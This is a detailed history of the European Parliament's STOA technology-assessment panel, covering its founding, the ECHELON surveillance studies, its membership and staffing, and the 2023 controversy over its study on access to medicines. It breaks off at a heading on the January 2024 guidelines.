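# The European Parliament's STOA Panel: history and institutional role

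## What technology assessment is and why the Parliament set up STOA

STOA is the European Parliament's own body for technology assessment, the study of a technology's likely effects on society in order to inform political decisions about it. A panel of Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) chooses the subjects, a small secretariat manages the work, and outside researchers carry out much of it. The initials originally stood for Scientific and Technological Options Assessment, and the body has kept them although it is now called the Panel for the Future of Science and Technology. STOA began as a pilot project in March 1987 and became permanent in September 1988.

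Three institutions make European Union law. The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts proposals, which the Parliament and the Council then amend and decide on. EU citizens elect the members of the Parliament (MEPs), while the Council consists of ministers from the national governments. Standing committees of MEPs do most of the Parliament's detailed work, each preparing its position on laws in one field, such as industry or the environment.

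Holdsworth, who headed STOA's staff, explained in *STOA*, a short paper from the mid-1990s, why this arrangement called for in-house advice. A growing share of the Commission's proposals concerned science or technology, and debate on them could depend on complex technical points. An MEP who could consult only the Commission's experts would have to accept the technical claims in the proposal under review on trust. Wennrich, in *The STOA Programme of the European Parliament*, another staff account from the same period, tied the independence of STOA's reports to this task of reviewing the Commission's proposals, and added that nobody would believe an assessment body that lacked objectivity.

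Technology assessment also has to deal with a problem of timing. Lawmakers can still steer a technology while it is new, but nobody knows much about its effects yet. By the time the effects are clear, controlling the technology has become slow and expensive. Assessors try to describe the likely effects early, and they usually give politicians a choice of policy options, with the probable consequences of each.

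The model for parliamentary technology assessment was the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which was created by an act of 1972 and operated from 1974 to 1995. A board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the two parties, governed it. The office produced about 750 studies, on subjects from acid rain to polygraphs, and by the end it had an annual budget of $21.9 million and a legal ceiling of 143 full-time staff. Despite the even split on the board, some Republicans came to see the office as wasteful and biased against their party, and after the party won control of Congress in the 1994 elections, Congress withdrew the office's funding. By then several European parliaments had copied the idea.

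### From Linkohr's report to a permanent body

In October 1985 the European Parliament adopted a report by the MEP Rolf Linkohr calling for a "European Parliament Office for Scientific and Technological Option Assessment". EPTA, the network of bodies that advise European parliaments on technology, quotes the report's argument in its *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions*. Linkohr argued that only "an autonomous technology assessment office" could meet the particular needs of committees and political groups when they took decisions that were both technical and political. The office would coordinate assessment work and award outside contracts to support it. TAB (2014), the German parliament's technology assessment office, describes those contracts as a supplement to the proposed office's own studies, which would mean Linkohr wanted in-house staff to do most of the research.

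The decision then passed to the Bureau, which consists of the President, the Vice-Presidents and the Quaestors and decides the Parliament's internal administrative matters. The Bureau approved the project in June 1986, and STOA started in March 1987 as an 18-month pilot. In September 1988 the Bureau made it permanent, on condition that it offer its services to all the standing committees.

PACE, the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe (a separate organisation from the EU), welcomed the trial, along with a new French parliamentary office, an inquiry commission of the German Bundestag and a motion in the British Parliament. Its members had a reason beyond a shortage of facts, observing that opinion on technological choices cuts across the main political currents and therefore divides the parties themselves. They concluded that parliaments should give elected representatives the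 means to learn about these choices and to question them.

The body the Bureau created kept Linkohr's phrase "option assessment" and the use of contractors, but it was not quite the autonomous office that Linkohr had called indispensable. A panel of MEPs nominated by the committees held political responsibility, and the staff formed a unit in the Parliament's Directorate-General for Research, part of the ordinary administration. The committees also proposed the projects, so the political groups, which Linkohr had named alongside them as users, had a less prominent role. STOA did have some distance from party management. According to Wennrich, it counted as an "organ of Parliament" outside the committee structure, so the informal deals by which the groups share out seats did not automatically apply to it. The arrangement probably brought the studies closer to legislation than a free-standing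 office would have done, but it left the choice of subjects to the politicians who would use the results.

The European Parliament's *History and mission* page, EPTA and TAB all say that STOA's pilot began in March 1987 and that STOA became permanent in September 1988. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the three texts share so much wording that they probably derive from one original. But the two dates are exactly 18 months apart, which matches the stated length of the pilot. Some accounts date the permanent body to 1987 instead. Wennrich, for example, writes that STOA was "established in 1987" after a brief pilot, but gives no months. Wennrich most likely confused the start of the pilot with the permanent body's creation, as the Parliament itself counts STOA's age from 1987 and celebrated anniversaries in 2007 and 2012.

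### STOA in the mid-1990s

According to Wennrich, STOA had a small team of 15 research managers and researchers, plus some budget and administrative staff, about a tenth of the staff US law allowed the OTA. Most of the 15 were outside experts rather than Parliament officials, and came as "STOA Scholars/Fellows" on contracts of one to two years. Such a team can bring in new expertise quickly, but it loses experience at the same rate. For some studies, STOA hired research institutes, laboratories or consultants. Its methods had therefore come fairly close to Linkohr's mix of in-house work and outside contracts.

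Each year the panel, which at that time had one MEP from each of 20 committees, drew up a workplan from the committees' proposals and gave priority to projects with a bearing on legislation. The 1995 plan, which ran until February 1996, had a handful of year-long "lead projects" at its core, with shorter studies, workshops and seminars around them. Their subjects included:

- environmental costs and taxes
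- scientific criteria for judging EU policy on ecologically sensitive zones of the Mediterranean
- nuclear safety and safeguards in Eastern Europe
- new biomedical technologies, from instruments and drugs to their ethical and legal implications
- the future of the car
- the "information society"

STOA's programme covered several subjects, including digital technology, and a good deal of it concerned the environment. Holdsworth's list of earlier projects includes hazardous waste, biodiversity, renewable energy, nanotechnology and the use of telecommunications in transport. MEPs were especially interested in the Mediterranean and asked for studies of desertification, forest fires and pollution of the sea. STOA involved countries outside the EU in the pollution project and held a workshop for it in Cairo in November 1992.

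By this time STOA had counterparts elsewhere in Europe, and together they formed the European Parliamentary Technology Assessment network (EPTA) in 1990. Wennrich credits the idea to Lord Kennet of the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology in London. The other early partners were the Rathenau Institute in the Netherlands, OPECST in France, TAB in Germany and the Danish Board of Technology. They hoped to improve their work by exchanging studies and experience. Enrique Barón Crespo, then President of the European Parliament, became the network's patron. STOA's offices served as its base, and a full-time coordinator worked there from 1 February 1992. When Congress closed the OTA, these six European bodies were already doing similar work and sharing it with one another.

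### The study of political control and the ECHELON committee

The early study that drew the most attention was about policing and surveillance. *The ECHELON Affair* (Piodi and Mombelli, 2014), a history from the Parliament's archives unit, traces it to 1996, when the British MEP Glyn Ford proposed the subject to the panel. The press was already reporting rumours of a worldwide eavesdropping system. "We needed to have an idea of what is available and possible," Ford told European Voice, a Brussels newspaper. STOA gave the work to the Omega Foundation, a research group in Manchester. Its researcher Steve Wright had an interim study ready for the panel on 18 December 1997 and for the civil liberties committee on 27 January 1998, according to *An Appraisal of the Technologies of Political Control* (Omega Foundation, 1998), a later summary for MEPs.

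Besides eavesdropping, *An Appraisal of Technologies of Political Control* (Wright, 1998) surveyed crowd-control weapons, prison technology, interrogation and torture equipment, and the export of these technologies to repressive governments. Wright asked the Parliament to reaffirm its ban on plastic bullets and to have police stop using pepper gas until independent European researchers had studied its risks. He also recommended common codes of practice for closed-circuit cameras, with yearly audits. A notice on the title page described the text as a working document for consultation, not an official publication of STOA or the Parliament.

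Wright's study became famous for two of its 110 pages, on communications interception networks. They described ECHELON, a system that the United States ran with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand under the secret UKUSA agreement. Wright wrote that ECHELON worked by "indiscriminately intercepting very large quantities of communications" and then using software to pick out whatever was valuable. He also wrote that its targets were mainly non-military: governments, organisations and businesses in virtually every country.

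Piodi and Mombelli credit Wright's study with revealing ECHELON for the first time in a "semi-official" document, and they describe STOA's research as a distillation of what the international media had already reported. Wright quoted, for example, a 1996 book by the New Zealand journalist Nicky Hager. The study therefore showed that serious published claims existed and that no parliament had properly debated them, but it did not verify the claims independently. Wright took the US National Security Agency's access to European telecommunications as given and asked for further research only on the constitutional issues it raised.

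Reactions divided quickly. Statewatch's *EU surveillance report* (1998), from a group that monitors civil liberties in Europe, praised an "excellent report". MEPs sent the Commission a series of questions, and it replied that it could not act on unofficial information. In September 1998 Commissioner Martin Bangemann told the Parliament that no member state, company or citizen had supplied evidence that the system existed. The Parliament's first resolution on the matter, two days later, was mild and dealt mostly with transatlantic relations. MEPs accepted that electronic surveillance had a "vital role" against terrorists and organised crime, but asked for democratic control and an open debate.

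Meanwhile, the civil liberties committee had asked STOA for follow-up studies. One, again by the Omega Foundation, looked further into crowd-control weapons, according to Statewatch's *EU* bulletin. The other, the European Parliament's *Development of surveillance technology and risk of abuse of economic information*, came out in five parts in 1999 and combined a survey of expert opinion with new research. In the second part, the British journalist Duncan Campbell went further than Wright had and alleged that ECHELON had outlived its Cold War purpose and now served industrial espionage. His examples included a 1994 contract for a surveillance system in the Brazilian rainforest, which the French firm Thomson-CSF lost to an American company, and a 1995 aircraft sale to Saudi Arabia, which Airbus lost to its US rivals. In both cases the Americans had reportedly overheard evidence of bribery.

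Campbell presented this work at a hearing of the civil liberties committee in February 2000. Graham Watson, who chaired the committee, thought the second study said too little about industrial espionage and invited affected companies to come forward. The Greens gathered 170 signatures for a committee of inquiry, which could have demanded documents, but the leaders of the political groups rejected the request. On 5 July 2000 the Parliament set up a weaker temporary committee instead. The formal reason was that a committee of inquiry could investigate only breaches of Community law, which did not cover foreign policy or police cooperation. Piodi and Mombelli suspect that the larger groups also wanted to spare the United Kingdom. The temporary committee's first task under its mandate was to verify the existence of the system "whose operation is described in the STOA report".

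The temporary committee had 36 members and a year to work. Carlos Coelho of Portugal chaired it, and the German Social Democrat Gerhard Schmid wrote its report. Members heard journalists, lawyers, encryption experts and officials. When a delegation travelled to Washington in May 2001, the National Security Agency, the CIA and the Departments of State and Commerce cancelled their meetings with it. In *Report on the existence of a global system for the interception*, Schmid (2001) had to rely on indirect evidence: the type and size of antennas at known listening stations, declassified American documents, and statements by former intelligence employees.

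The committee agreed with Wright that the system existed. *Echelon interception system* (2001), an official European Parliament summary, concedes that there was no formal proof, but reports that members considered the system's existence "no longer in doubt" because so many statements were consistent with one another. Members also accepted that the system was used to intercept private and commercial messages.

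Schmid understood Wright to have claimed that the National Security Agency routinely intercepted all e-mail, telephone and fax traffic in Europe, but the committee judged that monitoring all communications was impossible in practice. The system depended mainly on satellite links, and in regions with heavy traffic only a very small proportion of messages travelled by satellite. The rest went by cable and radio, to which the five countries had only limited access. They also had too few analysts to read everything they did intercept.

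The committee found less support for Campbell's accusation, which Schmid noted rested on reports in the American press. It agreed that US agencies listened in on companies bidding for contracts, which the US government justified as a way of detecting bribery, and it saw a real risk that the information would end up helping American competitors. People often alleged that this had happened, but "no such case has been substantiated".

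Schmid added in a footnote that STOA's documents were "not subject to scientific review". STOA's founders had made its usefulness depend on its credibility, so the remark was uncomfortable to read in a report of the Parliament, even if the main claim in the 1998 study had held up.

The full Parliament endorsed the committee's conclusions on 5 September 2001 by 367 votes to 159, with 34 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *Parliament calls for a European surveillance system to be set up* (2001). The European Parliament's own summary lists 154 votes against. MEPs asked member states to bring their intelligence laws into line with the European Convention on Human Rights, and urged citizens and firms to encrypt their messages. The attacks of 11 September, six days later, stalled the debate. In November 2002 the Parliament passed another resolution, regretting that the Council and the Commission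 had not reacted adequately to the first.

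## Who sits on the panel, who leads it and who staffs it

The panel decides on STOA's work, and the secretariat carries it out. A smaller group, the STOA Bureau, prepares the panel's meetings. It consists of the panel's chair, its two vice-chairs and one Vice-President of the Parliament.

At its meeting on 18 January 2024, the panel approved a proposal by the Italian MEP Patrizia Toia for a foresight study on how to design the EU's next research funding programme, according to the minutes (STOA, 2024). It also dropped an exhibition planned for the week after Easter and asked the secretariat to make videos about the past parliamentary term instead. Outside researchers also present their work at panel meetings. According to the European Science-Media Hub's *Europe's dual-use challenge* (2026), a team from the Centre for Strategy and Evaluation Services was due to present a study of technologies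 with both civilian and military uses on 26 November 2026.

### The STOA Rules

When Wright and Campbell wrote their studies of surveillance, STOA had no single set of rules. It worked under a series of decisions by the Parliament's Bureau, which, according to EPTA, collected them into one text in October 1999. On 13 January 2003 the Bureau adopted the first STOA Rules, which defined STOA's mission, internal bodies and conditions for projects. A new version, adopted on 19 April 2004, took effect that July and made the panel much smaller.

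The Parliament's Bureau has revised the Rules many times since. The amendments of 4 May and 11 November 2009 added a European dimension to STOA's mission, created the post of second vice-chair and made the panel's own priorities a criterion for choosing projects. The amendment of 18 May 2015 enlarged the panel.

The European Parliament's page about STOA's history lists no later amendments, but the Rules have changed since then. The Parliament's *STOA-reglement* (2019), the Dutch edition of the Rules, records amendments of 12 September 2016 and 1 October 2018, the second of which gave the body its present name. A completely new text followed on 15 April 2019 and came into force that July. The Parliament's Bureau amended it on 13 January and 9 March 2020.

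The Vice-President responsible for STOA drafts changes to the Rules and the Parliament's Bureau adopts them, so STOA does not control the process. The 2019 text also required the Vice-President to report on STOA's work before the parliamentary term ended in 2024, so that the Bureau could review the Rules again.

### How the seats add up

The 2004 Rules cut the number of committees with seats on the panel from 20 in the mid-1990s to six. *New rules for Parliament's scientific and technological options assessment unit*, an article from CORDIS, the EU's research news service, describes a panel of 15 voting members: the responsible Vice-President, four MEPs from the industry, research and energy committee (ITRE) and two from each of five other committees. The Rules as they stood after March 2020 keep this basic structure but add a third tier.

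| Source of members | 2004 Rules | Rules after March 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Vice-President responsible for STOA | 1 | 1 |
| Industry, research and energy (ITRE) | 4 | 6 |
| Agriculture; employment; environment; internal market; transport | 5 × 2 = 10 | 5 × 3 = 15 |
| Civil liberties; culture; international trade; legal affairs; regional development | 0 | 5 × 1 = 5 |
| Total | 15 | 27 |

Most of the growth came in 2015, when the panel went from 15 members to 24 and the culture and legal affairs committees gained representation. Kuljanic and Cunha (2015), in *Science and technology*, a post on the Parliament's research blog, expected this to bring more varied proposals and closer ties to committee work. EPTA took the enlargement as a sign of high interest among MEPs, and some independent evidence supports that reading. In October 2014 the environment committee asked for four seats instead of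 two and put off naming its members. New MEPs also submitted more than 40 proposals for studies and workshops for 2015.

The environment committee seems to have received three seats. Accounts from 2015 give only the total of 24 members, but that total fits if environment and the other four middle-tier committees had three seats each, alongside one Vice-President, six ITRE members and one member each from culture and legal affairs. The remaining three committees joined later. Kuljanic and Millar (2019) counted 25 members in October 2019, so the last two committees probably joined through the two amendments of early 2020.

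The panel may now have a 28th member. The Civic Tech Field Guide's *Panel for the Future of Science and Technology (STOA)*, a directory entry last modified in June 2026, gives 28 MEPs from twelve committees. The European Parliament's own page still gave 27 members and eleven committees in January 2026, but the entry otherwise follows its wording closely and so may be based on a later version. One more committee with one seat would explain the difference. Adding it would also have required a further amendment to the Rules, which list every committee by name.

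The directory does not name the twelfth committee. According to the European Parliament's *Meet the chairs of Parliament's committees*, MEPs turned the subcommittees on public health and on security and defence into full committees in December 2024, so either could be the twelfth. Public health used to belong to the environment committee, which has three seats, while the defence committee would have an obvious interest in work such as the 2026 study of dual-use technologies. Neither point is conclusive, and 27 is still the last figure the Parliament has confirmed.

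ITRE's share of the votes fell from 27% to 22% as the panel grew, but it still has twice as many seats as any other committee. The six committees from 2004 together hold 21 of the 27 seats. They cover research, industry, farming, transport, jobs, consumer protection and the environment, so the weighting favours MEPs whose work involves funding or regulating technology in a particular sector. Committees that mainly deal with law and rights have far fewer seats. The civil liberties committee, which had asked STOA for the follow-up studies on surveillance, had no seat under the 2004 Rules and has one today.

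ITRE's six members cannot control the panel alone, since they need eight more votes for a majority of the full membership. Any MEP or body of the Parliament can ask STOA for a study, and STOA has had to serve all the committees since 1988. But half of the Parliament's 22 standing committees, including foreign affairs and budgets, had no seat in the eleven-committee panel, and many of them no longer have a vote on what STOA does.

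Each committee with seats must name its panel members within three months of its own formation and notify the Parliament's Bureau. Members serve for two and a half years, half a parliamentary term, and can serve again. If one leaves early, the replacement serves only the rest of the period. Every MEP may attend the panel's meetings, and the public can watch them online, but only panel members vote.

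### The STOA Bureau

The panel elects its chair and two vice-chairs. The Vice-President responsible for STOA is automatically a member of the STOA Bureau. The Vice-President also convenes the first meeting of each new panel and chairs it until the panel elects a chair.

In practice, such elections are uncontested. At a half-hour meeting on 22 October 2014, each post had one candidate, proposed by a political group, and the panel elected all three by acclamation, according to the minutes (STOA, 2014). Paul Rübig of the centre-right European People's Party (EPP) became chair, Eva Kaili of the Socialists and Democrats (S&D) first vice-chair, and Evžen Tošenovský of the European Conservatives and Reformists second vice-chair. Only five committees had appointed their panel members by then.

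By 2014 the political groups were clearly arranging STOA's leadership among themselves, as they have since, whatever distance STOA had kept from their deals over seats in the 1990s. One Polish member told the meeting that her group had also agreed on her substitute. In 2014, 2019 and 2024, the EPP and S&D took the top two posts and a smaller group took the third. In October 2019, for example, Kaili continued as chair, with Christian Ehler of the EPP as first vice-chair and Ivars Ijabs of the liberal Renew Europe group as second. Sharing the posts gives the main groups a stake in STOA's work and makes it harder for any one of them to dismiss a study as a rival's project, a risk that the American OTA's evenly split board had not prevented. It also means that panel members have had little real choice of leader.

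The current team dates from 24 October 2024. The European Science-Media Hub's *European Parliament's Science and Technology Panel (STOA) elects its leaders* (2024) names them as follows:

- Christian Ehler (EPP, Germany), chair
- Lina Gálvez (S&D, Spain), first vice-chair
- Ivars Ijabs (Renew Europe, Latvia), second vice-chair
- Victor Negrescu (S&D, Romania), the responsible Vice-President of the Parliament

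Ehler had already chaired the panel in the previous term. *Linking tech, science & policy* (Filote and Furman, 2024) quotes him calling STOA "the best place for a depoliticised debate" on academic freedom in Europe. The team's mandate of two and a half years runs until about spring 2027. Negrescu's seat was not affected when Tilly Metz of Luxembourg replaced Nicolae Ștefănuță, another Romanian Vice-President of the Parliament, in November 2026 (The Brussels Times, *Greens MEP secures vice-president role with majority in EU Parliament*, 2026).

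Before 2009 the STOA Bureau had only three members, as there was a single vice-chair. Its best-known chair from that period was Philippe Busquin, a former European Commissioner for research. CORDIS's *Busquin to head Parliament's scientific assessment panel* reports his election, which followed the 2004 reform. He knew EU science policy from his work at the Commission, but he was an odd fit for a body meant partly to free MEPs from relying on the Commission's experts.

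The STOA Bureau matters more than its modest formal task suggests, because the panel has so little time. The Rules require at least six meetings a year, but the panel usually meets once a month in Strasbourg, on the Thursday of Parliament's plenary week, from 9:30 to 11:00. Even twelve such meetings would total only 18 hours a year, including presentations by researchers. The panel usually decides on proposals after the Bureau has made a recommendation, though it can change, merge or reject them.

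The Vice-President is the only panel member whose vote against a study can send the decision to a higher body. If the panel approves the study anyway, it needs the consent of the Parliament's Bureau, to which all 14 Vice-Presidents belong.

### The secretariat and its place in the EPRS

By 2014 the secretariat had moved from the Directorate-General for Research to the European Parliamentary Research Service (EPRS), Parliament's in-house provider of research and briefings for MEPs. Within EPRS, it is part of the Scientific Foresight Unit, which belongs to a directorate for impact assessment. EPTA's *European Parliament*, a profile of STOA, names Marcus Scheuren as head of the unit.

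The profile gives no staff or budget figures, and older records contain only indirect evidence. Five people from the unit attended the panel's first meeting in October 2014, but others may have been absent, so it is unclear from this whether the team had shrunk since the 1990s. STOA must publish an annual report that covers its spending. The panel approves the report and the Parliament's Bureau receives it.

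The unit does more than serve the panel. In 2014 it gained a Scientific Foresight Service, which explores several possible futures of a technology to show lawmakers consequences they might otherwise miss. It also houses the European Science-Media Hub's team. The hub is a STOA project that began in 2017 and trains journalists to report on science. Kuljanic and McCormack describe a series of EPRS publications on emerging technologies, such as drones, synthetic biology and metamaterials, as part of STOA's turn towards foresight. The unit's report *Ten technologies which could change our lives*, from early 2015, was meant to help the panel and the committees set their priorities.

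The move into the EPRS therefore helped STOA in several ways. Unlike a team of visiting fellows, a permanent research service can keep people who know how to commission a study and remember what earlier ones found. Staff can also write a short paper on a new technology while contractors are still working on a long study, and they can use the EPRS's blog and other channels to reach MEPs outside the panel. When STOA surveyed its 15 panel members and a sample of Parliament staff in early 2014, respondents considered it a credible source but saw a need to promote it better, especially among MEPs who did not sit on the panel.

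The panel's loss of independence is harder to measure. The panel decides what STOA does, but the EPRS employs the people who do it and manages STOA's part of the Parliament's budget. The panel cannot sign contracts itself, so it asks the authorising officer, the official with legal power to commit the money, to sign them. When the same unit also publishes papers intended to shape the panel's priorities, its staff gain some influence over the agenda they are supposed to carry out. The panel's members are politicians who work on STOA part-time and meet for 90 minutes a month, so they could easily miss this influence.

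To keep STOA distinct, the European Parliament's Rules assign it long-term work and leave short-term and sector-specific studies to the research services. This division is hard to maintain because STOA's secretariat is itself part of a research service. Having outsiders carry out most of the studies is a stronger safeguard. The Rules require open scientific research free of vested interests, and neither the panel nor the full Parliament normally votes on the findings. The panel must also publish its contractors' studies unless an independent scientific review is unfavourable.

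STOA had never had the autonomy that Linkohr wanted for it, so it did not lose that autonomy in the move. The secretariat, however, now had to serve the EPRS, a larger institution with its own publications and priorities, as well as the panel. The limits of the administration's powers over STOA's work were still unsettled in 2023, when they caused an open dispute.

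## How a proposal becomes a study, and what happens when a study is disputed

Article 1 of the STOA Rules gives STOA three long-standing tasks. It supplies committees and other parliamentary bodies with independent studies of new technologies and how best to respond to them. It organises forums where politicians discuss scientific developments with researchers and the wider public. It supports technology assessment in the member states, especially the newer ones, for example by helping to create or strengthen national capacity. The European Parliament's page about STOA's mission lists only these three, but the 2019 Rules contain a fourth task, dialogue between MEPs, scientists and journalists, which the European Science-Media Hub carries out.

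STOA can only advise. It does not draft laws, and committees do not have to follow its studies. Under the Rules, a study's results need only be useful to the Parliament as a lawmaker, and its findings might not reflect the majority view there.

Much of the forum work consists of workshops and talks. In early 2024, STOA was planning an annual lecture on democracy and a session with experts on enriched uranium for nuclear reactors. It has also run a scheme that pairs MEPs with scientists so each can see how the other works. The European Science-Media Hub publishes interviews and articles, and its team regularly compiles reviews of science coverage with a monitoring tool from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, according to STOA's minutes from February 2024. In 2022, according to the hub, STOA launched a Forum for Academic Freedom. That forum's best-known product is the Academic Freedom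 Monitor, a series of studies on how well EU countries protect the freedom to research and teach.

### From proposal to publication

Once a proposal has reached the panel, usually with the STOA Bureau's recommendation, members judge it by four criteria, which the European Parliament's *Projects* page gives as follows:

- the relevance of the subject to the Parliament's work
- the scientific and technological interest of the proposal
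- its strategic importance and its fit with the panel's priorities
- the availability of scientific evidence on the same subject

The criterion about evidence could count for or against a proposal. If there is hardly any research on a subject, a contractor has little to assess, but if there is plenty, another study may add nothing. The Rules do not specify which problem should matter more or give any of the criteria a weight, so the panel has a lot of discretion. It can have outside scientists evaluate a proposal before it votes. Their contracts bar them from carrying out other STOA projects, so they cannot compete for the work they evaluate.

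Projects take one of two forms. A technology assessment examines a technology that researchers already understand fairly well, looks for medium- and long-term opportunities and problems, and ends with policy options. Scientific foresight deals with uncertain trends that could change society over 20 to 50 years. Researchers first collect the widest possible range of trends and effects, including unlikely ones. They then examine existing laws against the futures that might follow, so that MEPs can see early which laws would help or hinder a future they want. STOA does not always keep to that time span. Patrizia Toia's foresight study, for example, concerned a research programme due to start in 2028.

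Once the panel has approved a project, the secretariat usually looks for a contractor. Until 2004, the Parliament invited expressions of interest every three years and kept a list of people and organisations that wanted to bid for projects. According to CORDIS, the 2004 Rules introduced public calls for tenders and required the contractor to build a team from several scientific institutions in several member states.

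CORDIS's *Parliament publishes call for scientific consultancy services* describes the first call, which sought a provider for four to six assessments a year. The Parliament set aside €400,000 for 2004, or between €67,000 and €100,000 per assessment, and expected to spend about €2 million over five years. The provider also had to supervise three postgraduate fellows a year and would bear "sole scientific responsibility" for the results. The Parliament soon cancelled the call and promised a new one, according to CORDIS's *Parliament cancels STOA consultancy call*.

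Since 2005, one of STOA's main contractors has been the European Technology Assessment Group (ETAG), a consortium of research institutes led by ITAS, the technology assessment institute in Karlsruhe, Germany. In May 2023, ITAS's *Policy advice to the European Parliament* announced that the group had won a new framework contract, which sets the general terms in advance so that STOA can order individual studies without a full tender for each. ETAG's recent work includes a study of using hydrogen to cut emissions from European industry.

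STOA also uses contractors other than ETAG. EPTA notes that STOA signed framework contracts with several consortia in 2014, and the Rules also allow contracts for single studies. Still, after two decades of working for STOA, ETAG knows what MEPs can use, and it also has a reason to keep its client happy. The main protections against that incentive are mandatory open tenders and optional outside review.

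Under the European Parliament's Rules, contractors manage the project, analyse the subject, develop scenarios and policy options, and explain the results in terms non-specialists can follow. They keep the panel informed of interim findings. Up to 15% of the price may go towards publicising the project.

The panel can send a finished study to independent scientists for review and delay publication until they have given their opinion. It may publish their review alongside the study, and it can withhold the study permanently only if the review is negative.

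In practice, authors also present their results to the panel, and members' comments can still change the text. When researchers presented one study on 16 March 2023, members made suggestions that the authors worked into the complete version, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2023). The Rules did not cover this step, including whether a member could insist on an answer or whether the secretariat had to wait for one before publishing. This gap became a public problem in October 2023.

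### The study on access to medicines

The disputed study had gone through the usual stages. Three Italian health economists wrote it: Simona Gamba of the University of Milan, Laura Magazzini of the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna in Pisa and Paolo Pertile of the University of Verona. The project started in March 2023, according to EPTA's *Improving public access to medicines and promoting pharmaceutical innovation*, a few months after the panel confirmed public health as one of its priorities. Maria Manuel Leitão Marques, a Portuguese Socialist, was the panel member responsible for it.

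Gamba, Magazzini and Pertile (2023), in *Improving public access to medicines and promoting pharmaceutical innovation*, examined how the EU rewards companies for developing drugs. The main reward is exclusivity, a period in which patents or other legal protections keep competitors out. Exclusivity encourages investment, but it can also lead to high prices. And because the reward depends on sales, companies have little reason to develop drugs for very rare diseases, or new antibiotics that doctors should use sparingly. The authors reviewed more than 230 publications. They also contacted 35 experts, of whom 24 agreed to an interview between July and September. They then set out a baseline and five policy options:

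- Option 0: keep the current rules.
- Option 1: coordinate intellectual property and purchasing at EU level. A procurement authority would negotiate one EU price, and countries would contribute according to their ability to pay, with a right to opt out.
- Option 2: limit excess profits, especially on drugs developed with public money. This would require companies or governments to disclose more about research costs and public funding.
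- Option 3: redesign the incentives. Patents would stay, but some other protections would become shorter. For antimicrobials and the rarest diseases, health systems would pay for access to a drug regardless of how much of it they used.
- Option 4: create a public European research and development infrastructure for medical needs that private companies neglect.
- Option 5: combine options 1, 3 and 4.

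The authors recommended option 5, though they acknowledged that joint purchasing would need broad agreement among governments and that a public infrastructure would take time and a lot of money to set up. By recommending one option, they went beyond the usual practice of describing the choices and leaving the decision to politicians.

The recommendation was more sensitive because the Commission had proposed a major reform of EU pharmaceutical law on 26 April 2023. The proposal included a voucher for companies that develop a priority antimicrobial. The holder could sell the voucher or use it to prolong protection for another drug. Gamba and her co-authors thought this would be easy to introduce but listed concerns about health budgets and about patients who needed the other drug. Pernille Weiss, a Danish EPP member who sat on the STOA panel, was also one of the MEPs drafting the Parliament's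 response. According to Science|Business' *EU Parliament science panel to update rules after pharma report controversy* (2023), her draft was closer to the industry's position than the study was.

### How the study disappeared and came back

Gamba presented the study to the panel on 19 October 2023. Leitão Marques welcomed the recommendations but called them "challenging". Weiss questioned the methods and asked who was "inspiring" the authors to reach their conclusion, according to The European Conservative's *Mystery as EU Pharma Report Disappears, Reappears*, which draws on reporting by Politico. She said she would send more questions.

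The drug industry's European federation, EFPIA, also objected. According to BUKO Pharma-Kampagne's *Was nicht passt, wird behindert* (2023), EFPIA emailed Weiss and the panel's chair, Christian Ehler, on 25 and 26 October with a list of what it considered errors in the study and points they could raise with other members. BUKO is a German group that campaigns on drug policy and is critical of the industry. STOA's secretariat also received comments from EFPIA and passed them to the authors, who did not have to respond.

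STOA published the study on Friday 27 October. That day Weiss emailed the other panel members and asked for the study to be held back until the authors had answered her questions. By Monday 30 October it was no longer on the website.

STOA's communications staff first told Politico that panel members had asked for the removal. A later official statement denied that individual members were behind it and said that STOA had published the study by mistake before it was final. The secretariat called this a "clerical error". Weiss and Ehler both denied any part in the removal, and Ehler said that Weiss had simply used the panel's rules. Politico reported that the two were a couple. Transparency groups saw a possible conflict of interest, which Ehler denied.

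The secretariat's account has some support. On 16 October, before the presentation and the complaints, the European Science-Media Hub's *New STOA study on better access to medicines in the EU* (2023) said the study would appear "once finalised", so staff expected a further step. The two explanations could also both be true. If staff considered a study with open questions unfinished, Weiss's email could have alerted them to what they then regarded as their own mistake.

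But in their written answers the authors called the text of 27 October the "final version" and inferred that the two MEPs had based their questions on an earlier draft. ForumDD, an Italian group that reposted the deleted study, reports another justification from STOA, that it had published the study before the panel's approval procedure. This is hard to reconcile with the Rules, under which the panel approves findings only if it has ordered an outside review, and nobody had requested one. ForumDD had an interest in the matter, since it was campaigning for a public medicines infrastructure much like the one in option 4.

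At the panel's meeting on 23 November, several members argued that STOA had no grounds for the delay. Leitão Marques warned of a "dangerous loophole" if any member could hold up a study whose conclusions they disliked. Michèle Rivasi, a French Green, asked whether the head of STOA's administration had decided alone, and said such conduct would discredit STOA. Marc Botenga, a Belgian MEP from outside the panel, said even a suspicion of censorship looked bad, and proposed giving every political group a seat.

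The critics had the stronger case on procedure, because only a panel decision to seek a review gave clear grounds for holding the study back. But they did not show that EFPIA or the two MEPs had caused the removal. The secretariat said it often received unsolicited comments on studies and forwarded them to authors for information only. EFPIA said it wanted expert opinion of this kind to be "openly shared and discussed". After a request by the journalist Alexander Fanta, the Parliament released 60 pieces of correspondence about the study (Fanta, 2023, *Documents on STOA pharma report*).

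STOA published the final study on 23 November, with the MEPs' questions and the authors' answers attached. STOA also put the original version back online, according to BUKO. The European Conservative dates the study's return to 6 November, but it describes a 15-page text that read like a presentation. The full study is about 90 pages long, so the text that reappeared that day was probably the slides or a summary.

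Weiss had asked 11 questions and Ehler nine, and some exposed weaknesses. Weiss pointed out that the authors had stated as fact that taxpayers pay twice for the same innovation, although their source had only raised the possibility. The authors changed the wording to "may pay twice" and added more references. Ehler asked why they had recommended the most far-reaching option when it had the least empirical support. They replied that there could be no direct evidence on untried measures, that they had suggested pilots for these, and that other readers might weigh the advantages and drawbacks differently.

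Other objections were weaker. Ehler thought that the authors relied too much on research about innovation in general, but they estimated that about 85% of their sources dealt specifically with pharmaceuticals. Weiss doubted that the interviewees covered the field. Six of the 24 came from the drug industry, and the authors listed other STOA studies with between five and 56 interviews. They added an appendix on the interviewees' backgrounds and on how many had answered each question, but the recommendation stayed the same.

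On 4 December, the committee for the environment and public health held a presentation and discussion of the study, according to minutes from the European Parliament (2023).

### The guidelines of January 2024

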